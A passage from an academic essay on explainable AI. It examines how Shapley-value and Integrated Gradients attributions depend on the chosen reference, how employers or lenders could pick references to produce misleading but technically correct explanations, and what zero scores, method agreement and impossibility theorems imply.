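Kumar and colleagues, who are critical of Shapley scores in general, grant that they match our intuitions about importance when a model simply adds up the effects of its features. Unfortunately, these are also the models in which a free choice of reference is most powerful. Let the model be linear, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, and let the reference be a single input $r$. Moving feature $j$ from $r_j$ to $x_j$ changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are, so

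$$\phi_j = \beta_j (x_j - r_j).$$

We can also read the equation backwards. To give feature $j$ a score of $\phi_j$, set its reference value to

$$r_j = x_j - \frac{\phi_j}{\beta_j}.$$

This works for every feature whose coefficient is not zero, and for all of them at once.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by $f = 2a + b$, where $a$ is years of experience and $b$ is the number of certificates. One applicant has 3 years and 4 certificates, which gives her 10 points. Her scores against three references are:

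| Reference | Output for the reference | Score: experience | Score: certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 1 certificate | 11 | −4 | 3 |
| 1 year, 6 certificates | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| 5.5 years, −16 certificates | −5 | −5 | 20 |

The first row would lead her to think her experience held her back and her certificates helped, and the second would lead her to think the reverse. Both may be fair, since she might well be competing with one person who has more experience than she does and another who has less. But nobody has −16 certificates, so someone must have produced the third row by starting with the scores −5 and 20 and solving for the reference.

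All three rows describe the model correctly. In each one, dividing a score by the difference between the applicant and the reference gives 2 for experience and 1 for certificates. But a reader who sees only the scores, and not the reference, can't do this. The scores −5 and 20 are compatible with any nonzero coefficients, so she can't learn from them how the employer ranks people. Once the employer states the reference, she can check whether the list is right.

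Software users meet milder versions of the third row. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model of a person's height, weight and gender, and compares the person with a baseline of zero for every feature. Nobody is zero inches tall, and the zero for gender is possible but arbitrary, since it stands for whichever gender the programmer coded as 0. Swapping the codes gives an equivalent model but different scores. Using the average as the baseline removes the dependence on coding but doesn't make the choice neutral. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

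Choosing the contrast can make a narrower range of attributions correct when a model's output is yes or no. In the men-only hiring model, the man's score for sex equals the share of women among the references, so it can only range from 0 to 1.

### Which references are legitimate

The two theories of explanation supply several limits, and they do different amounts of work.

The foil has to be a real alternative. An applicant with −16 certificates is not one under either theory, because contrastive theory needs a second case to compare and Woodward requires a coherent description of the change. Van Fraassen also requires every foil to be false, which excludes more cases. For example, an applicant with 5 years of experience and no certificates also gets 10 points, so she provides no false foil, even though the attribution scores calculated against her are −4 and 4.

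But "real" could mean possible or present in the data, and the difference matters for the hiring model that requires both features. When the male good lifter is compared with any applicant in the company's pool, his score for sex is never higher than his score for lifting, so no selection of actual applicants, however biased, can give sex the higher score. Compared with a woman who lifts well, he would get 1 for sex and 0 for lifting. The pool contains no such woman, but there could easily be one, and she is the person an auditor would most want to ask about. It therefore seems better to require that the reference be possible than that it occur in the data.

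**Fact and foil should have comparable histories.** Lipton's Difference Condition works best when two cases are alike in most respects. For a model's output, the relevant history is the input, so the condition favours references that share most of their values with the person. An applicant with 3 years of experience and 2 certificates differs from ours only in certificates, which therefore account for the whole difference of 2 points. An applicant with 1 year and 6 certificates also has 8 points, but the difference of 2 then splits into 4 for experience and −2 for certificates.

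However, comparability comes in degrees, and Lipton gives no threshold. Matching the two cases also hides the effect of any feature they share. If an employer compares a woman only with other women, her sex receives an attribution of zero even in a model that penalizes it. Sundararajan and Najmi also matched on a feature when they chose a baseline of the loan applicant's age, but they did so for a good purpose. Lipton's condition does not specify which features to match.

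Averaging over references creates a further loophole. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that references centred on the person yield nonzero scores only if the function is strongly nonlinear or has a particular kind of symmetry. In the employer's linear model, our applicant gets scores of 2 and 1 against an applicant with 2 years and 3 certificates, and scores of −2 and −1 against one with 4 years and 5 certificates. Both references are possible people quite similar to her, and both comparisons are informative, but the scores average to zero for each feature. An employer could send her this average and tell her that nothing about her made any difference.

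The person asking for the explanation should choose the contrast before anyone computes the scores. The explainer then has to accept whatever scores result and can't work backwards from chosen scores to a contrast. Merrick and Taly's procedure follows this order, and *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise recommends choosing the background data to fit the contrastive question. In practice, many people never state a question, and the software uses the training data by default. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* reports that Google advises using a single baseline only when there is an "informative reference", but whether a reference is informative depends on the asker's interests.

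The order of events can't make a list true or false. If an employer happens to choose the reference that the applicant would have chosen, the scores are as accurate as if the employer had asked the applicant first. The rule is closer to registering a clinical trial before collecting the data, which makes a favourable result more credible because the researchers have less opportunity to pick one result out of many.

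A feature that the model doesn't use gets zero attribution under any fixed reference (Merrick and Taly, Proposition 2), so even a dishonest explainer can't give it credit by choosing the reference. This limit is the closest attributions come to excluding astrology. An employer who wants to credit a feature the program never uses has to change the value function as well.

### Whether the contrast settles what is relevant

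The philosopher Christopher Pincock proposes a simpler answer to Kitcher and Salmon, on which the contrast determines what is relevant. We would then have no separate relevance relation to choose, and Kitcher's objection, which depends on that choice, would fail. The historian and the astrologer would be asking the same question about Kennedy, and the astrologer's answer would be false because the stars made no difference to whether he died on that day rather than another.

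The proposal has trouble with the porch light example because the father contrasts the light's being on with its being off both when he expects to hear about visitors and when he is worried about the wiring. A defender would need a finer contrast for the second case, perhaps between current that flows through the switch and current that bypasses it. Similarly, the carriage-builder and the civic planner in Hanson's car accident example both contrast the driver's death with survival. We can separate their questions if the carriage-builder is comparing this car with one that has sound brakes and the planner is comparing this corner with one that has a clear view. In both examples, the contrast determines what is relevant only after we describe it in more detail than the questioner did.

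Attributions allow a more precise test. The question "Why did she get 10 points rather than 8?" does not determine her attribution. Applicants with 2 years and 4 certificates, 3 years and 2 certificates, and 1 year and 6 certificates all get 8 points. Compared with each in turn, her scores for years and certificates are 2 and 0, 0 and 2, and 4 and −2. If she asks instead why she did better than the applicant with 3 years and 2 certificates, only certificates can be relevant, and in a linear model their score must be 2. So a contrast does what Pincock wants when it is between two inputs rather than two outputs.

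The contrast limits which features can receive credit, but when features interact, it doesn't determine how much credit each one gets, even when it specifies two complete inputs. Shapley's formula and Integrated Gradients divided the output of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ differently for the same input and baseline. The contrast also doesn't determine whether we should imagine changing a number in the program or a fact about the person.

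If a theory can treat every difference between two answers as a difference in the question, it also becomes hard for anyone to disagree about an explanation. Lina Jansson argues in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement* (2014) that philosophers have neglected such disagreement and that causal theories have difficulty accounting for it. Newton's theory of gravitation, which Cani discusses, is an example. Newton and his contemporaries thought that the *Principia* did not fully explain gravitation, because it did not identify the cause of gravity. As the theory's successes accumulated, physicists paid less attention to the question of cause and eventually treated it as illegitimate. The earlier and later physicists seem to have held opposing views about whether something was missing from the theory, and the later ones thought that they had learned better.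 If we said that the two groups only had different relevance relations, we would have to conclude that they never disagreed.

The dispute over conditional scores may be real in the same way. Both sides accept that, in the men-only model, lifting gets 0.05 under the conditional rule and 0 under the marginal rule. A pluralist can say that each number is the correct answer to a different question. This is trivially true if the question is "what is the conditional Shapley value of lifting?", because any method, even one that assigns scores at random, is correct about what that method returns.

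To find out whether two people disagree, we should look for a question that both would accept and that doesn't mention a method, such as "What about this man led the program to recommend him?" If one person answers "partly his lifting ability" and the other "only his sex", they disagree, and at most one of them is right. "Does knowing that an applicant lifts well help to predict the program's recommendation?" is a different question, and someone who offers 0.05 as part of an answer to it doesn't disagree with a person who says that the program ignores lifting.

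### Explainers who pick the favourable answer

The dishonest employer discussed so far is hypothetical. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou examine what companies that provide explanations could gain from the disagreement between methods. They concentrate on companies that choose among explanations without changing the data or the model. A company can switch to another technique, change the settings of its current one, or rerun a randomized technique until it returns a convenient explanation. The explanation the customer receives is still, in their words, "technically correct".

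Their main example uses counterfactual instances. They took one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset and asked ten algorithms what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and another changed only the applicant's other investments. A third changed all fourteen features, including sex, and a fourth found no answer. By switching between algorithms, a lender could get any of the features into the explanation.

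Goethals and colleagues describe several motives for manipulating explanations. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, and leave out that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. An employer could give useful advice to the applicants it wants and tell the others that they would need to be a different age. A company could also sell advertising, so that an applicant told that she needed to know the programming language Python sees an offer for a Python course. These scenarios are hypothetical. They show that such manipulation is easy and that some companies would profit from it, but not how often it happens.

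The harm also depends on whether the parties' interests conflict. Goethals and colleagues adopt a distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings from Sebastian Bordt and others. Data scientists debugging their own company's model don't want to be misled, so they gain from seeing several explanations. A bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination have opposed interests, and the bank chooses the explanation.

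Attribution scores give it the same opportunity, even if it obeys most of the limits above. Suppose the employer's model adds 3 points for men, so that $f = 2a + b + 3m$, and accepts anyone with at least 13 points. A woman with 3 years of experience and 4 certificates has 10 points, and the model rejects her. A man with the same record would have been accepted. The employer can choose between two accepted applicants with 15 points each:

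| Reference | Score: experience | Score: certificates | Score: sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 4 years, 4 certificates | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Woman, 5 years, 5 certificates | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Both references are possible people whose outputs differ from hers, and both lists are accurate. The employer will want to send the second list. If she had asked why the man got the job and she did not, she could object that the second list does not answer her question. But if she asked only why the model rejected her, she would have no way of knowing that another comparison was available.

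Goethals and colleagues propose that regulators should for now require companies to disclose the method and its settings. Later, they want agreed standards for which method to use in which situation, with a say for the people affected, and independent auditors to check compliance. They concede that disclosure would not prevent all manipulation, but it would make it harder for a company to keep changing its method. For attributions, the settings have to include the reference. A woman who learns that the employer compared her only with other women can see why her sex scored zero. Requiring the employer to use the same references for every applicant would also help, because the backwards calculation needs a new reference for each person.

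If applicants chose the reference instead of the employer, they too could choose one that serves their interests. The rejected woman could pick a man with exactly her record. The scores would then be 0, 0 and −3, and her sex would look like the only thing that counted against her. An auditor can do better by computing the scores against accepted men and accepted women separately. In this model, her sex scores −3 against every man and 0 against every woman.

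## When an attribution is a false answer to its own question

Suppose the auditor asks how much the rejected woman's sex counted against her compared with accepted men, and the employer answers that it scored 0. The right score against any man is −3. The employer can't defend the 0 by naming another comparison, because the auditor has already chosen one. The auditor's comparison is also legitimate, unlike a comparison with someone who has −16 certificates. The employer's answer therefore fails Woodward's first condition, that the statements in an explanation be at least approximately true.

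Anyone who knows the employer's formula can calculate the −3. For a large neural network, nobody has the right scores to compare against, so errors are harder to find. Scores of zero are the easiest to check, because people usually take a zero to mean that the feature was irrelevant, and researchers can build test cases in which they know which features are irrelevant.

### What a score of zero means

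"Irrelevant" has several meanings, and Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, try to separate them. Their model is the null hypothesis in statistics: before testing whether a drug has no effect, we have to define "no effect". A *null importance* is a precise statement of what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. For a feature $X_j$, a model $f$ and a real outcome $Y$, the main versions are:

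- *Functional*: changing the feature alone never changes the model's output, as with lifting in the men-only hiring model. Weaker versions require this only near a particular input, or require only that the output have a slope of zero there.
- *Statistical*: the feature carries no information about the outcome, either by itself ($Y \perp X_j$) or once we know all the other features ($Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$).
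- *Risk-based*: leaving the feature out does not raise the lowest prediction error that a given class of models can achieve.
- *Causal*: setting the feature by intervention does not change the distribution of the outcome.

Different fairness standards correspond to different items on this list, with the model's decision in place of the outcome. Demographic parity requires decisions to be statistically independent of a trait such as sex, while counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the trait would not change the distribution of decisions. The moving company's model that recommends every good lifter does not take an applicant's sex as an input, so sex is functionally irrelevant to it. But it recommends none of the women in the pool, so it violates demographic parity.

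One of Raskutti and colleagues' counterexamples separates two of the meanings completely. A dataset contains the same measurement twice, so $X_2$ always equals $X_1$. The outcome equals the measurement, and the model averages the two columns:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$$

Once we know one column, the other adds no information, so each is statistically irrelevant given the other. But changing the first column from 0 to 2 while leaving the second at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so neither column is functionally irrelevant. For a person with 2 in both columns and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives each column a score of 1. A method that drops a column, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy gives each column 0. Both results are correct, but anyone who concludes from the 0 that the program ignores the column is wrong.

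The meanings do coincide under some conditions. Given some technical assumptions, if the features fully determine the outcome and none is redundant, a feature is functionally irrelevant exactly when it adds no information about the outcome to what the others provide. If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random and that feature by itself carries no information about the outcome, it also has no causal effect on the outcome's distribution.

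### Zeros that do not show irrelevance

A method *targets* one of these senses if its designers meant it to detect that kind of irrelevance. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish targeting from *identifying* the irrelevant features by their zero scores, which requires that every irrelevant feature score zero and that every feature scoring zero be irrelevant. Many attribution methods guarantee only that irrelevant features score zero.

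A zero score from Integrated Gradients is meant to show that a feature is functionally irrelevant. For the earlier model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the output is 1 at both ends of the path. It rises along the first half and falls along the second, so the gradients cancel and the feature scores zero, although it is the only feature the model uses. The plain gradient is also zero at $x = 1$, the top of the curve. Contributions to a causal Shapley value can cancel too, because a feature may raise the expected output when it joins some groups of features and lower it when it joins others. Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules this out, and no evidence that it is common in practice.

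SAGE, which applies Shapley's formula to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, targets risk-based irrelevance but can give irrelevant features a positive score. Suppose $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. Once we know $X_3$, the other two don't improve the prediction, so we can leave out $X_1$ without making the prediction worse. But Shapley's formula also counts the orders in which $X_1$ is added before the others, where it does improve the prediction.

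A newer method, MinShap, replaces Shapley's average with a minimum. A feature then scores zero if it adds nothing to at least one group of features, which gives the right result for the chain. But MinShap's zeros are reliable only under *null monotonicity*, the condition that a feature that adds nothing to a group also adds nothing to any larger group containing it.

### Tests with known irrelevant features

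To see how much this matters, Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data with 18 features each, of which twelve were pure noise and six had a designed relation to the outcome. They generated each kind seven times at sample sizes of 50, 500 and 5,000, and measured the share of total importance each method gave to features that were irrelevant in a given sense. They applied methods such as Integrated Gradients to the true formula instead of a trained model, so training errors could not affect those methods' scores.

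On data with chains of causes, SAGE did worse than every other method because it credited the early causes, while MinShap gave them no credit. But when the outcome depended on products of two features, MinShap gave zero to all 18 features, including the six that determined the outcome. A feature in a product adds nothing without the other feature, so its smallest contribution is zero. The zeros for those six are false by the standard MinShap is meant to meet, because each of the six improves the prediction once the others are present.

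MinShap also gave every feature a score of zero when three useful features each had a close copy that the formula didn't use. Here the cause was noise. Each useful feature improves the prediction slightly even when its copy is present, but MinShap takes the smallest of many noisy estimates of this gain, which pushes the score down to zero.

On data with redundant pairs of features, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both members of each pair. This is correct in the functional sense because the formula used both. The method that drops one feature at a time gave all six paired features scores so low that they looked like noise. Raskutti and colleagues class one member of each pair as causally irrelevant, which is odd because the formula that generates the outcome contains it.

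Most of these methods score features for a whole dataset, so the results are only indirect evidence about scores for a single prediction. Tests of this kind also check only which features should score zero, so they can't show whether a score of 0.45 should have been 0.40.

For single predictions, Raskutti and colleagues compared five methods on ten images of a handwritten "0", five that a neural network classified with the most confidence and five with the least. When the network was confident, the plain gradient produced nearly blank maps, because a probability close to its maximum hardly responds to small changes. A blank map correctly indicates that a tiny change to any pixel would make little difference, but it is a false answer to the question of which pixels led the network to answer "0". Integrated Gradients avoided the problem by following the whole path from the baseline to the image.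 SHAP's maps were diffuse and MinShap's were clearer, but a clear map can be wrong, and the researchers note that more computing might sharpen both.

Their last case study used molecular data from 461 tumours, 362 ductal and 99 lobular. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) learned to distinguish the two types from 300 features. Given one tumour of each type, it would rank them correctly about 77% of the time. The researchers applied twelve attribution methods, and MinShap gave all 300 features a score of zero. The features must carry some information, since the model predicts fairly well from them, but many were close substitutes for one another. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its nearest match.

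The other methods gave conflicting results for particular molecules. Integrated Gradients gave a high score to the protein beta-catenin, because the predicted probability changes sharply with its level. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with a synthetic imitation, gave no sign that beta-catenin adds information to the other features. The pattern was reversed for one microRNA. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that results may conflict because the methods address different questions, not because one of them is wrong. That is plausible for beta-catenin. But their own simulations also contain plain errors, such as MinShap's scores of zero for the products, which are wrong if the question is the one MinShap targets.

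### Wrong quantities and small samples

A program can introduce an error before any sampling begins if it computes something other than what its designers defined. Kumar and colleagues compare the value function that defines each Shapley method with the one its algorithm estimates. The two functions differ for KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in the SHAP software, which estimates marginal scores instead of the conditional ones that define SHAP.

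For the men-only hiring model, the definition gives 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, while the algorithm gives 0.10 and 0. The program recommends every good lifter but only 90% of applicants overall, so lifting ability helps predict the recommendation. A reader who takes the 0 for a conditional score will conclude that it doesn't. Larger samples don't correct this, because they only bring the estimates closer to 0.10 and 0. Changing the algorithm would fix the error, and so would relabeling the numbers, because they are correct as marginal scores.

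The version of TreeSHAP that follows the splits of the trees has a related problem. It is supposed to estimate conditional scores, but Kumar and colleagues point out that trees contain no information about features they don't use. A tree for the men-only model would split only on sex, so TreeSHAP would give lifting a score of zero, although its conditional score is 0.05.

Sampling error, by contrast, shrinks as the sample grows. In Merrick and Taly's bike-rental example, the model predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on 8 May 2012, while its average prediction was 151. The hour of day scored −10 with 100 sampled references, but 3 with the full test set. Merrick and Taly calculate the 95% confidence interval as

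$$\bar\phi \pm \frac{1.96\, s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average score, $N$ is the number of references and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores against single references. Working backwards from the interval of −36 to 15 for 100 references, $s$ is about 130 rentals. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many references, yet the official KernelSHAP software at the time warned users who supplied more than 100.

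The correct value is 3, so an estimate of −10 reported without its range is a false answer, with the wrong sign. "Between −36 and 15" is vague but true, because the range includes 3. So whether sampling error makes an attribution false depends partly on whether the explainer reports the uncertainty.

Scores that don't depend on a model's learned parameters can't correctly answer any question about that model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a method, SplitLRP, whose scores are nearly independent of some of those parameters. Its pixel rankings hardly changed (a rank correlation of about 1.00) when the researchers randomized the last three layers of an image classifier.

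### Accurate scores that mislead

The score of 3 for the hour of day is accurate, but it suggests that the hour hardly mattered. Merrick and Taly found that the hour had the largest score of any feature, ignoring signs, in over 60% of the comparisons with single references. They then grouped the references that gave similar scores:

| References | Share of sample | Average prediction | Score: hour | Score: temperature |
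|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 151 | 3 | 47 |
| Group 1 | 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| Group 2 | 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| Group 3 | 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |
| Group 4 | 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| Group 5 | 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |

Nine in the evening is far better for rentals than the hours in group 2 and far worse than those in group 3. These large effects nearly cancel when weighted by group size, leaving an average of 3. More data can make this average more misleading, because a narrow interval around 3 looks like strong evidence that the hour is unimportant. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the individual comparisons before relying on their average. The 3 is correct as the hour's average contribution, and the only mistake is to infer from it that the hour has little influence.

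An accurate list of attributions can also answer a different question from the one the reader asked. An American lender that refuses credit must by law send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), both the regulation and its purpose require these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision. For the high-income applicant whom Merrick and Taly's lending model rejected, income scored zero in the comparison with all applicants, but not in the comparison with accepted ones. Merrick and Taly assumed that the lender accepts only 15% of applications, so most of the people in the first comparison were also rejected. The zero is accurate for the comparison with all applicants, but a notice saying that her income played no part in the rejection would be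 false.

Measuring *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour, may not settle such cases. Shanklin and colleagues show that measures of faithfulness can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures they discuss apply to explanations that pick out the important words in a text. *Sufficiency* is how far the model's score falls if we keep only those words, and a small fall is good. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls if we delete them, and a large fall is good.

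For example, suppose a model gives a film review a score of 0.1, plus 0.6 if it contains "superb" or "brilliant" or both, plus 0.2 if it contains "fun". A review with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation picks "superb" and another picks "fun":

| Explanation | Fall if we keep only this word | Fall if we delete this word |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.2 | 0 |
| "fun" | 0.6 | 0.2 |

"Superb" is better by sufficiency and "fun" is better by comprehensiveness, but neither measure contains an error. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish choices about what to measure from errors in measuring it, and argue that the setting has to justify the choices. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in its notices, and find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open. So a low faithfulness score shows that an explanation is false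 only if the measure matches the question the explanation was meant to answer.

### A check for real disagreement

When two methods give different scores, Sarpong and Commey recommend four steps before concluding that they disagree:

1. Verify that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method against a run with a larger budget.
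4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no difference that could account for it.

This check would remove much of the disagreement described so far. A map of single pixels and a map of whole patches differ at step 1. The marginal and conditional scores for the men-only model differ at step 2. Hwang and colleagues got a different top feature when they reran SHAP with new background cases because of sampling error, which step 3 is meant to detect.

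The check is incomplete because it omits the rule for dividing credit. Shapley's formula and Integrated Gradients gave $x_1$ scores of 170 and 180 in the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$. Both scores are exact and share an output and a baseline, so they pass the first three steps. Elsewhere, Sarpong and Commey include the path from the baseline to the input in a method's definition, which suggests that they would not call this a real disagreement either. But if every rule for dividing credit creates its own question, exact methods can never disagree. If the question is how much $x_1$ contributed, at most one of 170 and 180 is right, and nothing in the model determines which.

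Sarpong and Commey also hold that attribution methods fail when someone uses them to answer a question they were not designed for. They consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. Their account fits the blank gradient maps, but not KernelSHAP's zero for lifting or the −10 for the hour of day, which are wrong answers to the questions the methods were designed to answer.

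### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Even if disagreement between feature attributions does not always indicate an error, agreement might still indicate that there is none. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) applies the idea from the philosophy of science that a result deserves more trust if several methods with different weaknesses arrive at it. The paper calls an explanation *robust* if different methods produce it for the same prediction, and those methods produce different explanations for different predictions.

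Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two methods each pick the most important of ten features correctly 70% of the time, and their wrong picks are spread evenly over the other nine. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both make the same wrong pick in 1% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 9), so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

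Attribution methods are often far from independent. In a linear model with a single baseline, Shapley's formula and Integrated Gradients both give each feature its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, so they must agree. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method gave identical results for a linear classifier, so a user would have learned nothing new by adding a second or third method to the first. Across 116 features, their scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects of intervening on the features, but −0.054 with the direction of those effects, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.410.

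Schuster and Boge require the methods to have the same explanatory goal, so we should not compare an explanation of a whole model with an explanation of one prediction. This requirement needs to be stricter, because marginal and conditional scores both explain single predictions but ought to differ for the men-only model. If a program meant to compute conditional scores returns 0.10 and 0, its agreement with the marginal scores is a sign of an error. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that methods will agree, because they have different mathematical objectives.

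Agreement between models raises the same problem. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score based on how well the explanations from several equally accurate models agree, and recommends reporting an explanation with confidence if the score is above 0.7. Explanations that passed this threshold had an 89.2% probability of agreeing with those from a further model. This is good evidence of stability, but if the same attribution method explains every model, a flaw in the method can recur in every explanation without reducing the agreement.

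Schuster and Boge recognize that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so they first want each method to pass a test on its own. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. They cite research showing that adding a constant to the inputs changed several kinds of saliency map even though the predictions stayed the same. They also cite an example where the maps for two radically different predictions looked almost alike. The second requirement can't be strict, since a bank may reject two very different applicants for the same reason, and Schuster and Boge allow such exceptions.

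*XALIGN* (2026), which compares explanations visually, concludes that agreement between them makes a result less likely to be an artifact of one technique, but does not prove that the relationship a model has learned is correct or causal. Schuster and Boge are similarly cautious about their own criteria. The studies they cite show that failing the criteria is a reason for distrust, but not how often explanations that pass are correct. They write that researchers will need benchmarks with known correct explanations to find out.

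## Whether attributions support correct what-if answers

We can test an explanation of a prediction by changing the input, running the model again, and checking whether the scores would have led someone to expect the new output. This doesn't require a known correct explanation for comparison. It is the central test in Woodward's theory, which requires an explanation to answer what-if questions correctly. Contrastive theory suggests another test. If the foil is part of the question, naming a different foil should sometimes change the scores, and naming the right one should help people understand the model.

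### A theorem about nearby inputs

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would improve her chances, and she sees only the attribution score for income. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, without further assumptions about the model, she can't be sure of doing better than guessing.

The theorem covers every method with two properties. One is additivity, which they call completeness. The other is a form of linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The proof also needs two assumptions:

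- The reference includes values of the feature outside the small range that the applicant asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with a simple function, made of straight pieces, outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's problem as a hypothesis test. She has two hypotheses about the model near her own income, for example that the output rises with income and that it falls. She looks at the score and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis. The test's *specificity* is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Both are for the least favourable model in the class. Whatever rule she uses to interpret the score,

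$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If she ignores the score and tosses a coin, both probabilities are ½, which is already as good as the theorem allows.

A model with one feature is enough to show why. Its score is the output for the applicant minus the output for the reference. Let the applicant earn $50,000 and the reference person $30,000, and consider four possible models with invented numbers:

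| Model | Output at $30,000 | At $45,000 | At $50,000 | At $55,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Models A, B and C have the same score, but a raise would help the applicant under A, hurt her under B and make no difference under C. Models A and D behave identically near her income, yet their scores have opposite signs. In general, we can choose any behaviour near the applicant and any score, then adjust the output at the reference to produce that score. The earlier model $2 - (x-1)^2$, which had a positive score even though raising $x$ would not raise the output, is therefore not an exception.

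A pluralist can accept all of this. The 0.2 is a correct answer to why the output is 0.6 rather than the reference person's 0.4. In this one-feature model, it also correctly implies that the output would fall by 0.2 if the applicant earned $30,000. The theorem doesn't contradict Proposition 1, by which Shapley scores are averages of such comparisons. But to get from this what-if answer to the one she wanted, the applicant needs to know how the output depends on income, which is the generalization that Buijsman requires.

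The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy its two requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. This limit would hold even if every method gave the same scores. Sarpong and Commey attribute a different claim to the theorem, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

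Bilodeau and colleagues worry about a kind of inference that researchers already make. They cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. The example doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because a criterion is either in force or not, and the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. The worry is still reasonable, since a feature's contributions to different groups of other features can cancel in Shapley's formula even when it has only two values.

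### How often the scores mislead

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the bad cases are common, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a family of very simple models. Its simplest members are $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the input is $x = 1$. Raising $x$ slightly raises the output if $a$ is above 0.5. If the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the score is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 4. In about 31% of draws, $a$ falls between 0.5 and 4, and the score is negative although raising $x$ slightly would raise the output. For the whole family, Bilodeau and colleagues put the share of wrong signs between 25% and 50%.

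However, the stated conditions for this result are too loose. They also allow a single reference at $x = 0.87$, for which the same calculation gives the wrong sign in only about 1% of draws. With a reference this close to the input, the score is nearly the slope times the distance between them, so its sign is a good guide to the effect of small changes, as long as the reader knows which side of the input the reference is on. This is a practical benefit of Lipton's preference for comparing similar cases.

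Their experiments used real data, with five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test cases. To measure how a feature actually affected the output, they made 20 copies of each case, varied the feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. Then they tested whether they could use the attribution scores to predict whether raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, a smoothed version of it, and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were comparable to guessing on the images.

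The images are a hard test, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read a saliency map by regions. The results for tabular data are more worrying, since lenders and doctors use the scores on such data. The tabular results also fit the theorem. The gradient describes the model's behaviour very close to the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, at the reference. This isn't a problem for a linear model, because its output changes at the same rate everywhere.

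Someone who wants to know what a model would do at other inputs can also run it on them. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing ten features by 5%, such as ten pixels of a watermark, changes the output by more than 1%. The check would give no false positives and would detect over 90% of real effects, provided the output can't change faster than the input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this isn't a general replacement for attribution. But a bank with a specific what-if question has little reason to guess the answer from attribution scores.

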